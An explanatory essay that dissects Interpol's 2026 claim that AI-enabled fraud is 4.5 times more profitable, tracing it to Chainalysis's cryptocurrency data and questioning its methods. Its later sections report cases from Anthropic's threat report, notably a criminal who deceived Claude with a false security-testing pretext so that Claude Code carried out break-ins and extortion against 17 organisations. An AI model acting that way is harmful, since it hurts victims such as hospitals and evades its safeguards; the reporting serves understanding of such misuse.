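# Interpol's Finding That AI-Enabled Fraud Is 4.5 Times More Profitable

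## The Interpol report and the terms it uses

In March 2026 Interpol, the international police organisation, reported that fraud that uses artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimated 4.5 times more profitable than fraud that does not. Interpol took the figure from Chainalysis, a private company that traces cryptocurrency payments and sells its data to businesses and governments. Chainalysis compared only cryptocurrency scams, and found that those with visible payment links to sellers of AI tools took in about 4.5 times as much money on average as those without.

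Interpol (the International Criminal Police Organization) is an intergovernmental body with 196 member countries and headquarters in Lyon. It has no powers of arrest. Interpol describes its job as helping national police forces work together. It runs shared databases on crimes and criminals and a secure network that connects all the members, and its staff assist with investigations. Each country has a National Central Bureau, usually inside the ministry responsible for policing, which handles contact with the other countries. Much of Interpol's information about fraud therefore comes from its members.

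Interpol's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026) is the second edition of a survey first published in March 2024. When the first edition came out, Interpol (2024) warned that AI, large language models (AI systems that produce text and can hold a conversation), cryptocurrencies and criminal tools for hire allowed more professional fraud campaigns at little cost and without advanced technical skills. The second edition covers 2024 and 2025, and Interpol's Secretary General, Valdecy Urquiza, writes in the foreword that it focuses particularly on AI. Interpol released it on 16 March 2026, the opening day of the Global Fraud Summit in Vienna, which it organised with the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. The Wilson Center's *A Turning Point in Vienna*, written by one of the delegates, puts attendance at 1,400 people from over 124 countries, including ministers, police and regulators.

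Interpol defines financial fraud as "illegal activities that have the aim of financial gain through deceptive actions" to someone's detriment. The assessment covers only fraud against individuals and private entities, which excludes fraud against governments, such as false claims for state benefits. It covers nine types of fraud, from insurance fraud to sextortion, and has more than a dozen pages on regional trends. The chapter on technology and AI is one page long, though most of the other chapters also mention AI.

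Interpol drew its evidence from member countries, international organisations, academics, private companies, its own intelligence and, "where appropriate", public sources. The United Kingdom gave financial support. Interpol's own records include its Notices and Diffusions, the alerts and requests that police forces circulate to one another. The number of these messages related to fraud rose by 54 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Interpol uses this rise in one place as a sign of how large the fraud problem has become and in another as a sign that police are cooperating better, and it could be either. Other figures in the assessment, including the 4.5, come from outside bodies.

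In a disclaimer on the second page, Interpol states that it has not formally edited the text, that the content does not necessarily reflect the views or policies of Interpol or its member countries, and that readers are responsible for how they interpret the material. It says it took "all reasonable precautions" to verify the information but offers no warranty. International bodies put similar wording on many of their publications, so the disclaimer doesn't mean Interpol is disowning its work. Still, citing the 4.5 figure as an official Interpol finding claims more for it than Interpol does.

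### Where the figure stands

The 4.5 figure appears once in the assessment, in the last paragraph of the page on technology and AI (page 17). Interpol predicts there that AI-enabled schemes will very likely expand because they "are estimated to be" 4.5 times more profitable than fraud without AI. It doesn't say in that sentence who made the estimate. It cites a Chainalysis blog post of 13 January 2026 in a footnote, but the footnote mark is at the end of the next sentence, which is about AI making fraud more efficient and convincing. Interpol doesn't mention in the paragraph that the estimate concerns cryptocurrency scams.

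Interpol left the 4.5 figure out of the list of key findings at the front of its report. The list's finding on AI covers tools that clone voices and faces, and "agentic" AI, meaning AI that plans and carries out a series of steps with little human direction. Interpol does include its estimate of USD 442 billion in global fraud losses on that page, with the outside source named at the foot, so a rule against borrowed numbers does not explain the omission.

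The press release of the same day reverses the order. Interpol (2026) lists this finding first of five: "AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods." The release omits the word "estimated" and doesn't mention Chainalysis, so journalists who relied on it could hardly have known that the figure was Chainalysis's estimate. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* says "investigators believe" AI-enabled schemes are about 4.5 times more profitable, which suggests that the figure came from detectives' case files rather than a company's payment data.

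One change of meaning, from revenue to profit, happened before Interpol was involved. PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* attributes the claim that AI-enabled scams were "more profitable" to Chainalysis's own blog post. A day after that post, the company's head of cyber threat intelligence described the same result to a US Senate committee as "4.5 times more revenue per scam" (Burns Koven, 2026, *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*). The data behind the figure are about revenue.

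In its headline warning, Interpol rates the global risk from financial fraud over the next three to five years as "high". This rating does not depend on the 4.5 figure and is best understood as a pooled forecast by governments. Interpol asked member countries how they expected fraud to develop at home, on a scale from disappearing to increasing significantly, and how much harm they expected in each of five areas (the economy, society, health, governance and security). It then combined the answers using a weighting that it does not publish. The risk is rated high in Africa and Europe, and moderate in the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and the Middle East and North Africa. Countries in the Middle East and North Africa expect fraud to level off.

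Interpol recommends that countries train investigators to recognise AI-generated material and make it a crime to use generative AI maliciously for impersonation, voice cloning and large-scale manipulation. It recommends collecting fraud reports centrally, so that patterns such as AI-enabled attacks show up sooner. It also wants public warnings to include concrete examples. Interpol followed its own advice on public warnings in October 2026 by launching a campaign of short AI-generated videos about deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered audio, images or video that imitate a real person (Interpol, 2026).

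### Kinds of fraud

AI-enabled fraud, in the broad sense, is any fraud in which the offender uses AI for some part of the work, such as writing messages, cloning a voice or holding a whole conversation. This includes both a fraudster who runs an email through a translation program and one who appears on a video call with someone else's face. Interpol switches between "AI-enabled" and "AI-enhanced" without defining either, so it is unclear how much AI a scheme must involve to count.

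The types of fraud have firmer definitions. Five of Interpol's nine come up again and again in the argument over the figure:

- Investment fraud means persuading people to put money into fake or misleading ventures, usually through a website or app that the fraudsters control. They often pay back the first deposit with a supposed profit, to build trust, and vanish once the victim has put in more. Interpol counts it among the types that cost individual victims the most.
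- Romance baiting starts as a courtship and ends as an investment fraud. The offender makes contact on social media or a dating app, builds a relationship over time, and then steers the victim towards a fake cryptocurrency investment, often with an app that displays invented gains. Chainalysis uses the older name, "pig butchering".
- In impersonation fraud the offender poses as a person or institution that the victim knows or might plausibly deal with, such as a bank, a tax office or a relative. It usually works through fear. Interpol has seen a rise in fake kidnappings, where criminals send AI-generated images of a family member and demand a ransom.
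- Business email compromise is impersonation aimed at companies. Offenders break into or imitate the email account of an executive or supplier and get an employee to send money. One firm in Singapore wired USD 42.3 million to an account in Timor-Leste after an email from a fake supplier. The authorities there intercepted USD 39 million and later recovered another 2 million.
- Sextortion is blackmail with explicit images, real or AI-generated. Interpol includes it because fraudsters now combine it with other schemes. People forced to work in scam centres, sites where large numbers of people carry out online fraud, have described instructions to try investment fraud first and turn to sextortion if that fails.

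A company like Chainalysis can see some of these types of fraud more easily than others. Romance baiting leads to cryptocurrency by definition. In business email compromise, the type Interpol encounters most often through its operations and its members' requests for help, the victim normally pays by bank transfer. If criminals later convert the money into cryptocurrency, an analyst may see it arrive but will have more trouble telling what kind of fraud it came from. A comparison of cryptocurrency scams therefore gives more weight to some of the types of fraud Interpol covers than to others.

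### Blockchains, profit and averages

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records every payment on a blockchain, a shared record kept by thousands of computers, each with its own copy, rather than by a bank. Anyone can read the amount and time of each payment and the addresses that sent and received the money. An address is a string of letters and digits that works much like an account number, but the blockchain lists no name with it, and a person can create as many addresses as they like.

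So an analyst who wants to know what a scam earned first has to work out which addresses belong to it. Chainalysis sells this service. It links addresses to real groups by combining the payment record with other information, such as reports from victims or charities. According to Burns Koven, a single identified payment to a scam can reveal hundreds of payments by other victims, the services the scammers buy and sometimes the site they work from. In one case, Chainalysis traced a ransom payment by a trafficking victim in KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, to a store of cryptocurrency that also held hundreds of millions of dollars in scam proceeds.

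The method is good at showing money coming in. It can also show some spending, such as a scammer's cryptocurrency payments to suppliers. Chainalysis put a scam in its AI group if the scammer had made such a payment to a seller of AI tools. The method cannot show the messages sent to the victim or whether a chatbot wrote them. It also cannot show software bought with a credit card or wages paid in cash, because those payments are not recorded on the blockchain.

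Revenue is the money a fraudster takes from victims, and profit is what remains after costs. For a large scam, those costs include staff, premises, lists of potential victims, social media accounts, software, and fees to the people who launder the proceeds. Suppose one scam takes USD 100,000 and costs USD 60,000 to run, leaving a profit of USD 40,000. A second scam uses AI and takes USD 450,000, which is 4.5 times as much revenue. If it costs USD 90,000 to run, its profit is USD 360,000, nine times the first scam's. If it costs USD 400,000, its profit is USD 50,000, only a quarter more than the first scam's.

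"Profitable" can also mean the return on each dollar spent, and the ranking can reverse on that measure. The first scam earns 67 cents of profit per dollar of cost, while the expensive AI scam earns 12.5 cents. Interpol does not specify which meaning it intends, and neither kind of profitability can be determined from the figure without cost data.

The remaining term is "average", which can refer to the mean or the median. The mean is the total divided by the number of cases, and the median is the middle value when the cases are ordered by size. If five scams earn USD 10,000, 20,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 900,000, the total is USD 1 million and the mean is USD 200,000, although four of the five earn USD 40,000 or less. The median is USD 30,000.

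Suppose a second group of five is identical except that its largest scam earns USD 50,000 instead of 900,000. The median is still USD 30,000, but the mean falls to the same figure. Comparing means would show scams in the first group earning almost seven times as much as those in the second, while comparing medians would show no difference. This matters for fraud because a few very large operations can take in more than hundreds of small ones. Burns Koven introduces the 4.5 figure as "on average" and, a few lines later, labels a different pair of numbers as medians, so the 4.5 is almost certainly a ratio of means.

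## How the 4.5 figure was produced

Interpol's footnote leads to a blog post that Chainalysis published on 13 January 2026, under a headline beginning "Record $17 Billion Estimated Stolen in Crypto Scams". Asia Times republished the analysis with the company's permission, and Burns Koven gave the same AI figures to the Senate committee the next day. Only a few paragraphs of the post are about AI, and most of the rest is about impersonation scams, money laundering and police seizures.

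### How Chainalysis sorted the scams

Chainalysis used payments to sellers of AI tools as a stand-in for AI use. The comparison has four steps:

1. Chainalysis works out which cryptocurrency addresses belong to a scam. It treats them as one operation, and the money arriving at them as that operation's revenue.
2. It identifies the addresses of AI vendors, meaning people who sell face-swap software, deepfake tools or large language models to scammers. The vendors in this comparison are Chinese and often trade through the messaging app Telegram.
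3. It looks for payments that connect scams to vendors. Operations with such an on-chain link form one group, the AI-linked operations. All the others are unlinked.
4. It calculates averages for the two groups and compares them.

Chainalysis continues to identify who controls which cryptocurrency addresses, and it revises its estimates as it does so. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) put illicit cryptocurrency activity in 2023 at USD 46.1 billion, almost double the USD 24.2 billion the company had reported a year earlier. Much of the increase came from criminal organisations such as the vendors on Huione, an online marketplace for scammers and money launderers. The 4.5 figure likewise reflects what Chainalysis knew in January 2026. As the company identifies more addresses, it may find that an operation earned more than it had estimated, or that an operation it had classed as unlinked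 had paid an AI vendor.

Incomplete knowledge can create a gap between the groups by itself, because the more of an operation's addresses Chainalysis knows, the more revenue it counts and the more likely it is to spot a payment to an AI vendor. Suppose a gang uses ten addresses, each of which takes in USD 100,000, and pays an AI vendor from one of them. If Chainalysis has found all ten, it counts one AI-linked operation with revenue of USD 1 million. If it has found only three, not including the paying address, it counts one unlinked operation with revenue of USD 300,000. Chainalysis doesn't estimate how much this contributes to the 4.5 figure.

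According to DL News, Chainalysis traced the spread of AI scam software to marketplaces such as Huione Guarantee, which hosted dozens of generative AI vendors. Burns Koven explains that these marketplaces, known as guarantee services, advertise vendors' goods and hold the buyer's money in escrow until the deal is complete. Merchants on them also sell lists of potential victims, web hosting and social media accounts. A blockchain doesn't record what a payment bought, so if a vendor sells deepfake software alongside other things, a payment to that vendor doesn't prove that the scammer bought AI. Chainalysis doesn't explain how it dealt with such cases.

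It also doesn't specify how large a payment has to be to count as a link. Payments to suppliers can be small. Lighthouse, a Chinese-language vendor of phishing kits (ready-made fake websites for stealing passwords and card details), received more than 7,000 deposits in three years, worth just over USD 1.5 million, or an average of a little over USD 200. If AI vendors charge similar amounts, a single purchase could put an operation with millions in revenue into the AI-linked group.

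Chainalysis doesn't state whether it counted all of an operation's revenue or only what came in after the scammers had paid the vendor. If it counted everything, the AI-linked total includes money that scammers took before they had the tools.

### The published numbers

Chainalysis gives three pairs of figures:

| Measure | AI-linked operations | Unlinked operations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per operation | USD 3.2 million | USD 719,000 | 4.45 |
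| Median daily revenue | USD 4,838 | USD 518 | 9.3 |
| Average transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The 4.5 is the ratio in the top row, rounded up. The dollar amounts show that Chainalysis uses "4.5 times more" to mean 4.5 times as much, not 5.5 times as much, as a strict reader could take it.

Median daily revenue is in some ways better evidence than the 4.5 figure, because a few very large operations could produce the 4.5 on their own, but not the 9.3 ratio between the medians. The typical AI-linked operation earned far more per day than the typical unlinked one.

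Still, large operations seem to raise both means. An unlinked operation earning the median USD 518 every day for a year would make about USD 189,000, roughly a quarter of its group's mean. An AI-linked operation earning USD 4,838 a day would make about USD 1.8 million, a little over half of its group's mean. Operations that ran for several years would also raise the means, but Chainalysis doesn't report how long operations lasted.

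The AI-linked operations received nine times as many transfers per day but only 4.5 times as much money overall. An operation's revenue equals its transfers per day multiplied by the number of days it runs and the average size of a transfer. If the group averages roughly follow the same rule, days multiplied by transfer size must be about half as large for the AI-linked operations. The published numbers are compatible with these operations running for half as long and receiving payments of the same size, or running equally long and receiving payments half the size. A shorter life would fit Chainalysis's description of these scams as quicker to scale up. Smaller payments would count against the idea that AI gets more money out of each victim.

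Chainalysis also plotted the operations by the number of transfers and the dollars they received per day, and divided the chart into four quadrants. It found 76 per cent of the AI-linked operations in the quadrant for high values on both measures. How unusual that is depends on where the dividing lines are. If Chainalysis drew them at the median for all operations, at most half of all operations could be in that quadrant, and 76 per cent would be well above the norm. Neither the post nor the testimony explains in its text where the lines are, or gives the matching percentage for unlinked operations. About a quarter of the AI-linked operations were low on at least one measure, so not every operation that paid an AI vendor was large.

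Chainalysis made similar comparisons for two other kinds of supplies. It found that scams using phishing kits were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than "regular scams", and their average transactions were four times as large. Scams that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective by the same measure, and their average transactions were twice as large. If "effective in dollar terms" means total revenue, phishing-kit users received 172 times as many payments as regular scammers, and buyers of bulk accounts received 119 times as many.

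Those ratios help show how to read the 4.5. Chainalysis estimates that some phishing kits cost less than USD 500, and argues that such cheap tools can do great damage at scale. It cites a network that sent fake road-toll messages and, according to a lawsuit by Google, took USD 1 billion from over a million people in three years. The more natural reading of the 688 ratio is that large criminal networks are more likely than small ones to buy kits, not that a small-time scammer who buys one can expect to earn 688 times as much. Chainalysis appears to have produced the 4.5, by far the smallest of the three ratios, by the same kind of comparison.

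### More payments or larger ones?

Chainalysis concludes from the additional transfers that AI lets scammers reach and manage more victims at the same time, and from the additional money that AI makes scams more persuasive. Burns Koven narrows the claim about persuasion slightly, to "the larger scams".

More payments bring in more money even if victims are no more convinced than before, so the additional money would be better evidence of persuasion if each payment were also larger. Dividing daily revenue by daily transfers in the published figures gives about USD 138 per transfer for the AI-linked operations and USD 133 for the unlinked ones, a difference of less than 4 per cent. On this calculation, almost all the additional daily revenue comes from more payments.

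The calculation is only suggestive, because it divides a median by what is presumably a mean. If three scams receive 1, 2 and 9 transfers a day and take in USD 100, 500 and 9,000, dividing their median revenue (USD 500) by their mean number of transfers (4) gives USD 125 per transfer. The true average is USD 800, or USD 9,600 over 12 transfers. The first figure is too low because it includes the biggest scam's transfers but leaves out most of its money.

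Chainalysis's own data suggest an error of this kind. The company puts the average scam payment in 2025 at USD 2,764, about twenty times the result of the division. The USD 138 and USD 133 are therefore poor estimates of what victims paid, and their closeness doesn't prove that payments in the two groups were the same size. The published figures also don't show that AI-linked scams received larger payments. Chainalysis could settle whether the sizes differed by publishing the average transaction in each group, as it did in relative terms for phishing kits and social media accounts.

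Even that would not fully separate persuasion from reach. A more convincing scam might persuade more people to pay without getting more out of each of them, which would show up as additional transfers. To measure persuasion, an analyst would need to know how many people the scammers contacted and how many refused, and a blockchain does not record refusals. Some scams barely rely on persuasion. Chainalysis reports that Chinese scammers regularly add malware that can empty a victim's account after a single click.

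### What Chainalysis leaves out

Burns Koven's testimony and the Asia Times text don't state how many operations were in each group, what period the comparison covers or how widely revenue varied within each group. They also give no margin of error and don't mention any attempt to match AI-linked operations with unlinked ones of a similar size or type. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation without Chainalysis's list of which addresses belong to which scams. Chainalysis has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells fraud-detection software and recommends its product Alterya at the end of the post. This is no reason to dismiss the figures, but it makes the missing details more important.

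The size of the groups matters because one case can strongly affect the mean of a small group. If there were 100 AI-linked operations and one of them took USD 200 million, it alone would account for USD 2 million of the USD 3.2 million average. Without it, the average would fall to about USD 1.2 million and the ratio from 4.5 to 1.7. Sums that large do occur, as in the KK Park case.

An earlier Chainalysis post allows a rough estimate of the share of scam operations that were AI-linked. Jakobson reports in *AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year* that in May 2025 the company found that 60 per cent of the money sent to known scam wallets went to scammers who used AI, up from a little over 20 per cent in 2024. If those scammers correspond to the AI-linked operations of January 2026, the averages imply that about a quarter of all operations were AI-linked when they received 60 per cent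 of the money, and about one in twenty when they received 20 per cent. Chainalysis may have defined AI use differently in the two posts, so the estimate could be well off.

The period matters because AI tools for scammers have spread quickly. If the comparison reaches back several years, the unlinked group includes operations from before most of these tools were on sale. The groups also weren't matched, so if AI vendors' customers mostly run one kind of scam, or were larger to begin with, the comparison would show a gap even if AI had no effect.

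Chainalysis counted an operation as "unlinked" if it saw no payment from the operation to a vendor it knew, so unlinked operations may also use AI. Chainalysis acknowledges that many scammers buy AI tools through traditional payment channels, and it expects virtually all scams to eventually use AI to some degree. It looked only at Chinese vendors, so a group in West Africa or Eastern Europe that gets its tools elsewhere would also count as unlinked.

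The published ratio could be too low if some of the operations not linked to AI did use it. If a tenth of them did and earned USD 3.2 million each, like the AI-linked operations, the rest would average about USD 443,000, and AI users would earn 7.2 times as much as non-users.

But hidden AI users can't be both common and as successful as the AI-linked operations. If more than about 22 per cent of unlinked operations earned USD 3.2 million each, their revenue alone would exceed the total for the whole unlinked group. So if AI use is widespread among unlinked operations, most of those users must earn much less than the AI-linked ones do. In that case, something besides AI use sets the AI-linked operations apart, perhaps the quality of their tools or the size and skill of the gangs that buy them.

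### How the wording changed

In the text of its January post that Asia Times republished, Chainalysis writes of "more money" and "more revenue per scam" but never of profit. Yet PYMNTS cited the post for the word "profitable" on the day it came out. AMBCrypto's *Crypto scam losses could reach $17B as approval phishing operations scale* cites a Chainalysis report of 17 June for the finding that AI-enhanced scams were 4.5 times more profitable than those without AI. Because two outlets attributed the word to different Chainalysis publications, the company probably did use it, perhaps in a part of the January post that Asia Times left out. If so, Interpol repeated the company's loose wording rather than introducing the error.

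Some writers use "profit" and "revenue" interchangeably. Alvaro (2026), in *Crypto crime 2025*, describes AI-supported scams as "more profitable for criminals, generating 4.5 times more revenue in each scam", but only the revenue claim is based on data.

Journalists also described operations without on-chain links to AI vendors as operations that don't use AI. Tom's Hardware's *Report estimates $17 billion worth of bitcoin was stolen in 2025 alone* compares AI-powered scams with "conventional social engineering tactics", though its next sentence gives the more accurate description, "on-chain links to AI vendors". Investment Executive correctly explains that Chainalysis started from known scammers who had bought AI tools with blockchain payments, but it calls the other group "more traditional operations" and then "scams not using AI". The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400%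 as AI supercharged fraud* calls that group "non-AI operations".

Chainalysis encouraged this reading. The heading above its figures is "AI-enabled scams extract 4.5 times more money", and only the text mentions that the comparison depends on visible payments. In the post, Chainalysis presents the comparison as a way to "estimate the scale and efficiency of AI", while Burns Koven made the more modest claim to the Senate that it lets the company "probe" them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* (2026) keeps the qualifications in one short sentence that gives the revenue per operation, the on-chain links and the ratio.

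The description of a second number from the same post changed in a similar way. Chainalysis reported that impersonation scams of all kinds grew by more than 1,400 per cent in 2025. TechRepublic's *AI-Powered Crypto Scams Drive Record $17B Losses in 2025* (2026) described this as growth in "AI-powered impersonation tactics". Chainalysis's leading example was the road-toll messages, and its account of them covers phishing kits and bulk texting but doesn't mention AI.

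INTERPOL made the biggest change when it extended the figure from cryptocurrency scams to "AI-enabled financial fraud schemes" in general. Its definition of financial fraud includes false insurance claims and fake supplier invoices, and Chainalysis's comparison is not evidence of how much AI increases the takings from either.

After giving the 4.5 figure, Interpol claims that AI "greatly boosts both efficiency and effectiveness" because fraudsters can target more victims and make each interaction more convincing. The only source it cites there is the Chainalysis post. The claim closely matches the company's two conclusions about reach and persuasion, and both texts refer to "the industrialization of fraud". Chainalysis was more cautious, writing that its metrics "suggest" greater efficiency and "potentially broader victim reach". Interpol's claim restates Chainalysis's interpretation of the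 same data, so it adds no independent support for the figure, though readers could easily mistake it for Interpol's own explanation based on what police have seen.

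## The case that AI makes fraud earn more

A fraudster's revenue depends on how many people they contact, what share of those people pay, and how much each victim sends. AI could plausibly raise the first two at once, and the gains would multiply. For example, a gang that contacts 1,000 people a week and gets USD 1,000 each from 2 per cent of them would take in USD 20,000. If AI let the gang contact 3,000 people a week and 3 per cent of them still sent USD 1,000 each, the gang would take in USD 90,000, or 4.5 times as much.

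The numbers are invented, but they show why a ratio of that size is not absurd. The Next Web argues that staffing used to limit the reach of romance and investment scams. A trained person had to keep up a conversation for weeks in the victim's language, so a network could only target as many people at once as its staff could talk to. It says generative AI removed that limit but left the deception itself unchanged.

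Interpol argues that AI makes fraud more persuasive by giving fraudsters realistic voices, faces and personal details. It also states that AI has made traditional detection methods and public warnings "largely ineffective", but cites no source for this. It is easier to accept the weaker claim that advice to watch for bad grammar, or to trust a familiar voice, loses much of its value once software can write fluently and copy voices.

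### What the payments can show

Chainalysis infers from the additional transfers that the scams reach more people, and from the additional money that they are more persuasive. The first inference is stronger. Long conversations take up staff time, so a gang with nine times as many payments must either employ far more people or make each one more productive, and AI is an obvious way to raise productivity.

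One victim may make several transfers, though, because investment fraud relies on repeat deposits. Thirty-five transfers could come from 35 people paying once or from seven people paying five times each. AI could therefore be helping fraudsters find more victims or keep each one convinced for longer. Either would support the general claim that AI helps fraudsters earn more, but we can't tell from the published counts which is happening.

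The inference that AI makes fraud more persuasive needs evidence from the techniques themselves. Interpol describes several techniques, and the sources behind them vary considerably in what they support.

### Cloned voices and invented identities

Interpol reports that criminals can make a highly convincing clone from just 10 seconds of audio and use it to get past authentication systems. It cites a January 2026 press release from Group-IB, a Singapore cybersecurity company that investigates online crime and sells fraud protection. Group-IB gives 10 seconds as the minimum for cloning a voice, and says criminals take the samples from social media, webinars and past phone calls. In its key findings, Interpol also says criminals can clone faces from "mere seconds" of material, but Group-IB gives no such figure for video.

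The longer study behind the release, Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026), repeats the 10-second figure without describing a test. It does mention an experiment in which Group-IB and the broadcaster Channel News Asia cloned a journalist's voice on a public platform. Group-IB presents this as proof that cloning is easy, but the study doesn't include how much audio they needed or whether the clone fooled anyone.

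One of its criminal cases is better evidence of persuasion. A finance worker in Hong Kong received a message requesting a secret transaction and suspected a trick, but transferred USD 25 million after a video call on which every other participant was reportedly a deepfake of a colleague. Group-IB is careless with the details, since elsewhere in the study the victim is a chief financial officer and the impostor a chief executive. The case also became famous because the fraud worked, and failed calls rarely make the news, so it shows that a deepfake can overcome suspicion but not how often that happens.

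Interpol also warns of "synthetic identity kits", packages containing AI-generated video avatars, voice clones and biometric data "at affordable prices". Group-IB puts the lowest price at USD 5. Its price list in *Weaponized AI* makes clear that the better tools cost far more:

| What the criminal buys | Price (USD) |
|---|---|
| Ready-made photos and documents for an invented person | 5–15 |
| A finished deepfake photo or video | 10–50 |
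| A voice-impersonation tool for phone calls | 1,000–3,000 |
| Face-swap software for live video | 1,000–10,000 |

Someone who wants to copy the Hong Kong fraud would therefore need something from the bottom of the table, not a USD 5 kit. Even USD 10,000 is little to an operation that takes in hundreds of thousands, so price alone would not deter established gangs.

Criminals use invented identities mainly to get past checks by banks and other companies. Between January and August 2025, Group-IB helped one financial institution detect 8,065 attempts to pass its identity check for loans with deepfake photos. Group-IB identified 88 devices behind them, or about 92 attempts per device if those devices account for all the attempts. This is good evidence that a few people can use AI to make many attempts. But the attempts targeted a lender's software rather than a person, the lender detected them,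 and Group-IB doesn't report how much money the fraudsters obtained.

The same lender's experience suggests that detection can still work. The number of new devices using deepfakes peaked at 64 in November 2024. Group-IB added new detection measures at the end of that month, and the number fell to two in December. It rose again at times in 2025 but stayed well below the peak. Group-IB sells such measures, so it has an incentive to publicise a success. Still, if defenders can adapt this quickly, the extra revenue from a particular AI technique may not last.

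### Chatbots and criminal marketplaces

Interpol describes online marketplaces that sell fraudsters everything they need, including phishing tools, fake trading platforms, money laundering and chatbots for "victim grooming" (slowly winning a victim's trust). It cites no source for this, but other investigators have found much the same.

The best evidence that chatbots help scammers comes from the *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) by Anthropic, which describes how criminals misused the company's Claude AI models. Anthropic found a Telegram bot, marketed to romance scammers, with more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot gave users access to several companies' models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. It also generated images for fake profiles and worked in several languages, for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. Anthropic concludes that the bot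 let scammers write persuasively in languages they did not speak natively, without the mistakes that usually alert victims.

The 10,000 users are the bot's customers, not its victims, and Anthropic doesn't report what they earned. In its example, a user asks the bot for a compliment to send to a potential victim. The scammer still sends the message, so the bot isn't grooming the victim by itself.

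Group-IB found a similar division of work in phone scams. In June 2025 it uncovered a scam call centre that mainly targeted customers of cryptocurrency exchanges, where software transcribed each call as it happened and suggested replies for the scammer. Group-IB concluded that such systems make scammers more efficient and consistent but don't fully replace them. This fits the argument about reach, because one person with a good drafting tool can keep more conversations going, in more languages, than one without.

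The marketplaces match the guarantee services that Chainalysis traces. Buyers on those services rate and review sellers much as they would on a legal shopping site, according to Burns Koven. When Telegram removed some accounts of the marketplace Huione, its sellers carried on elsewhere with little interruption. As an example of how international the trade has become, Interpol cites networks in Eastern Europe that sell phishing kits to scam centres in Southeast Asia, which then use networks in South Asia to launder the proceeds.

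AI removes only one limit on a scam's growth. A gang that triples its conversations also needs more fake websites and more ways to move stolen money, and these marketplaces sell those alongside the AI. This makes the effect of AI harder to measure, because a gang with access to the AI also has access to everything else sold there.

### Sextortion and fake kidnappings

AI enlarges the pool of possible victims most obviously in sextortion. A blackmailer once needed a real explicit image, or a victim who believed one existed, but can now use an image generator to make a fake from an ordinary photo. Interpol concludes that anyone whose pictures are accessible online is a potential victim. North American countries have told Interpol of criminals threatening boys aged 14 to 17 with AI-generated images.

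Sextortion also gives fraudsters a second chance to get money from someone who would not invest. Interpol considers combining sextortion with investment fraud a low-effort change that "significantly increases the probability of success". If Interpol is right, AI raises the share of contacts who pay, even if the investment pitch is no more convincing.

Interpol relies here mostly on reports from its member countries and gives no count of cases involving AI. It says AI has "likely" caused the recent surge in sextortion by making the crime easier and more effective. It cites a 2024 news article about Cambodia for the use of manipulated images in Southeast Asian scam centres. It also cites two academic papers, but for the finding that gangs may follow scripts, which concerns their organisation rather than AI. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, a review by the security company Trend Micro,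 offers some outside support. It lists free "nudifying" apps and virtual kidnappings among its examples of how deepfakes have gone from novelty to commodity.

In a virtual kidnapping, the criminals hold nobody and rely on the family's panic. Group-IB describes an American case that used a cloned voice. A mother heard what seemed to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing on the phone while a man demanded USD 1 million, later reduced to USD 50,000 in cash. The police confirmed that the daughter was safe. Group-IB doesn't mention a payment, so the criminals may have earned nothing even if the clone was entirely convincing.

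### Agentic AI and the Anthropic case

Interpol makes its boldest claim about agents. "Today," it writes, they can "autonomously plan and execute entire fraud schemes". If so, the case for higher earnings would be much stronger, because a gang could run as many schemes as it had computing power for. Interpol lists what the agents do and refers to Anthropic's report for an example. One case there, which Anthropic calls GTG-2002, matches the list item by item:

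| Interpol's description | What Claude did in GTG-2002 |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance of victims | Scanned thousands of internet-facing systems for weak points |
| Harvesting of credentials | Extracted login details from the networks |
| Infiltration of systems | Assisted with break-ins while they were under way |
| Selection of high-value data | Sorted stolen financial, medical and personal records |
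| Calculation of ransom amounts | Analysed victims' stolen financial data to set the demands |
| "Psychologically tailored, visually alarming ransom notes" | Wrote notes with each victim's own figures, for display on its computers |

In the data extortion case GTG-2002, a criminal used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs software, against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal stole their data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. Most demands were between USD 75,000 and USD 500,000.

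This isn't fraud under Interpol's definition, which requires financial gain through deception. The criminal deceived Claude with a false story about authorised security testing, but openly threatened the victims to get money from them. Interpol does count sextortion, another kind of blackmail, as a type of fraud. But a break-in at a hospital has little in common with the investment scams and impersonations that the rest of its assessment covers, and even less with the cryptocurrency scams that the 4.5 figure is based on.

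According to Anthropic, the criminal set the goal and gave Claude a standing file of instructions, with preferred methods and priorities for choosing targets. Claude did much of the hands-on work and made both tactical and strategic decisions, including how best to enter a network, which data to take and how to word the threats. Anthropic describes it as both a consultant and an active operator.

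Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end" and that one person could now do what might once have taken a team, as OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* recounts. It is therefore fair to say that the AI could "execute" the campaign, but not that it could "autonomously plan" it, because a person conceived the campaign and kept directing it. Anthropic reports what the criminal demanded but not whether anyone paid, so the case can't show what such an operation earns.

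Anthropic describes four fraud cases in a separate chapter. Besides the romance bot, it found criminals using Claude to profile potential victims from stolen browsing data, to improve a shop for stolen credit cards, and to build a service selling false identities. In all four, people used AI to make or run a tool for one part of a fraud. No case involved an agent running a scam from first contact to final payment.

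Another case in the report, which Interpol doesn't mention, is better evidence that AI increases what fraudsters earn. North Korean operatives used Claude to win and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false pretences. Such operatives once needed extensive technical training. Anthropic found that these operatives appeared unable to do basic programming or write a professional message without AI, yet they held well-paid engineering jobs. Without AI, they would presumably have earned little or nothing. Because the income comes as salaries, a comparison of cryptocurrency scams probably wouldn't include it.

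### How autonomous was fraud in 2026?

In March 2026, Interpol described attacks by autonomous AI as already happening. Two months earlier, in a press release that Interpol cites for voice cloning, Group-IB's chief executive, Dmitry Volkov, had placed such attacks "in the near future".

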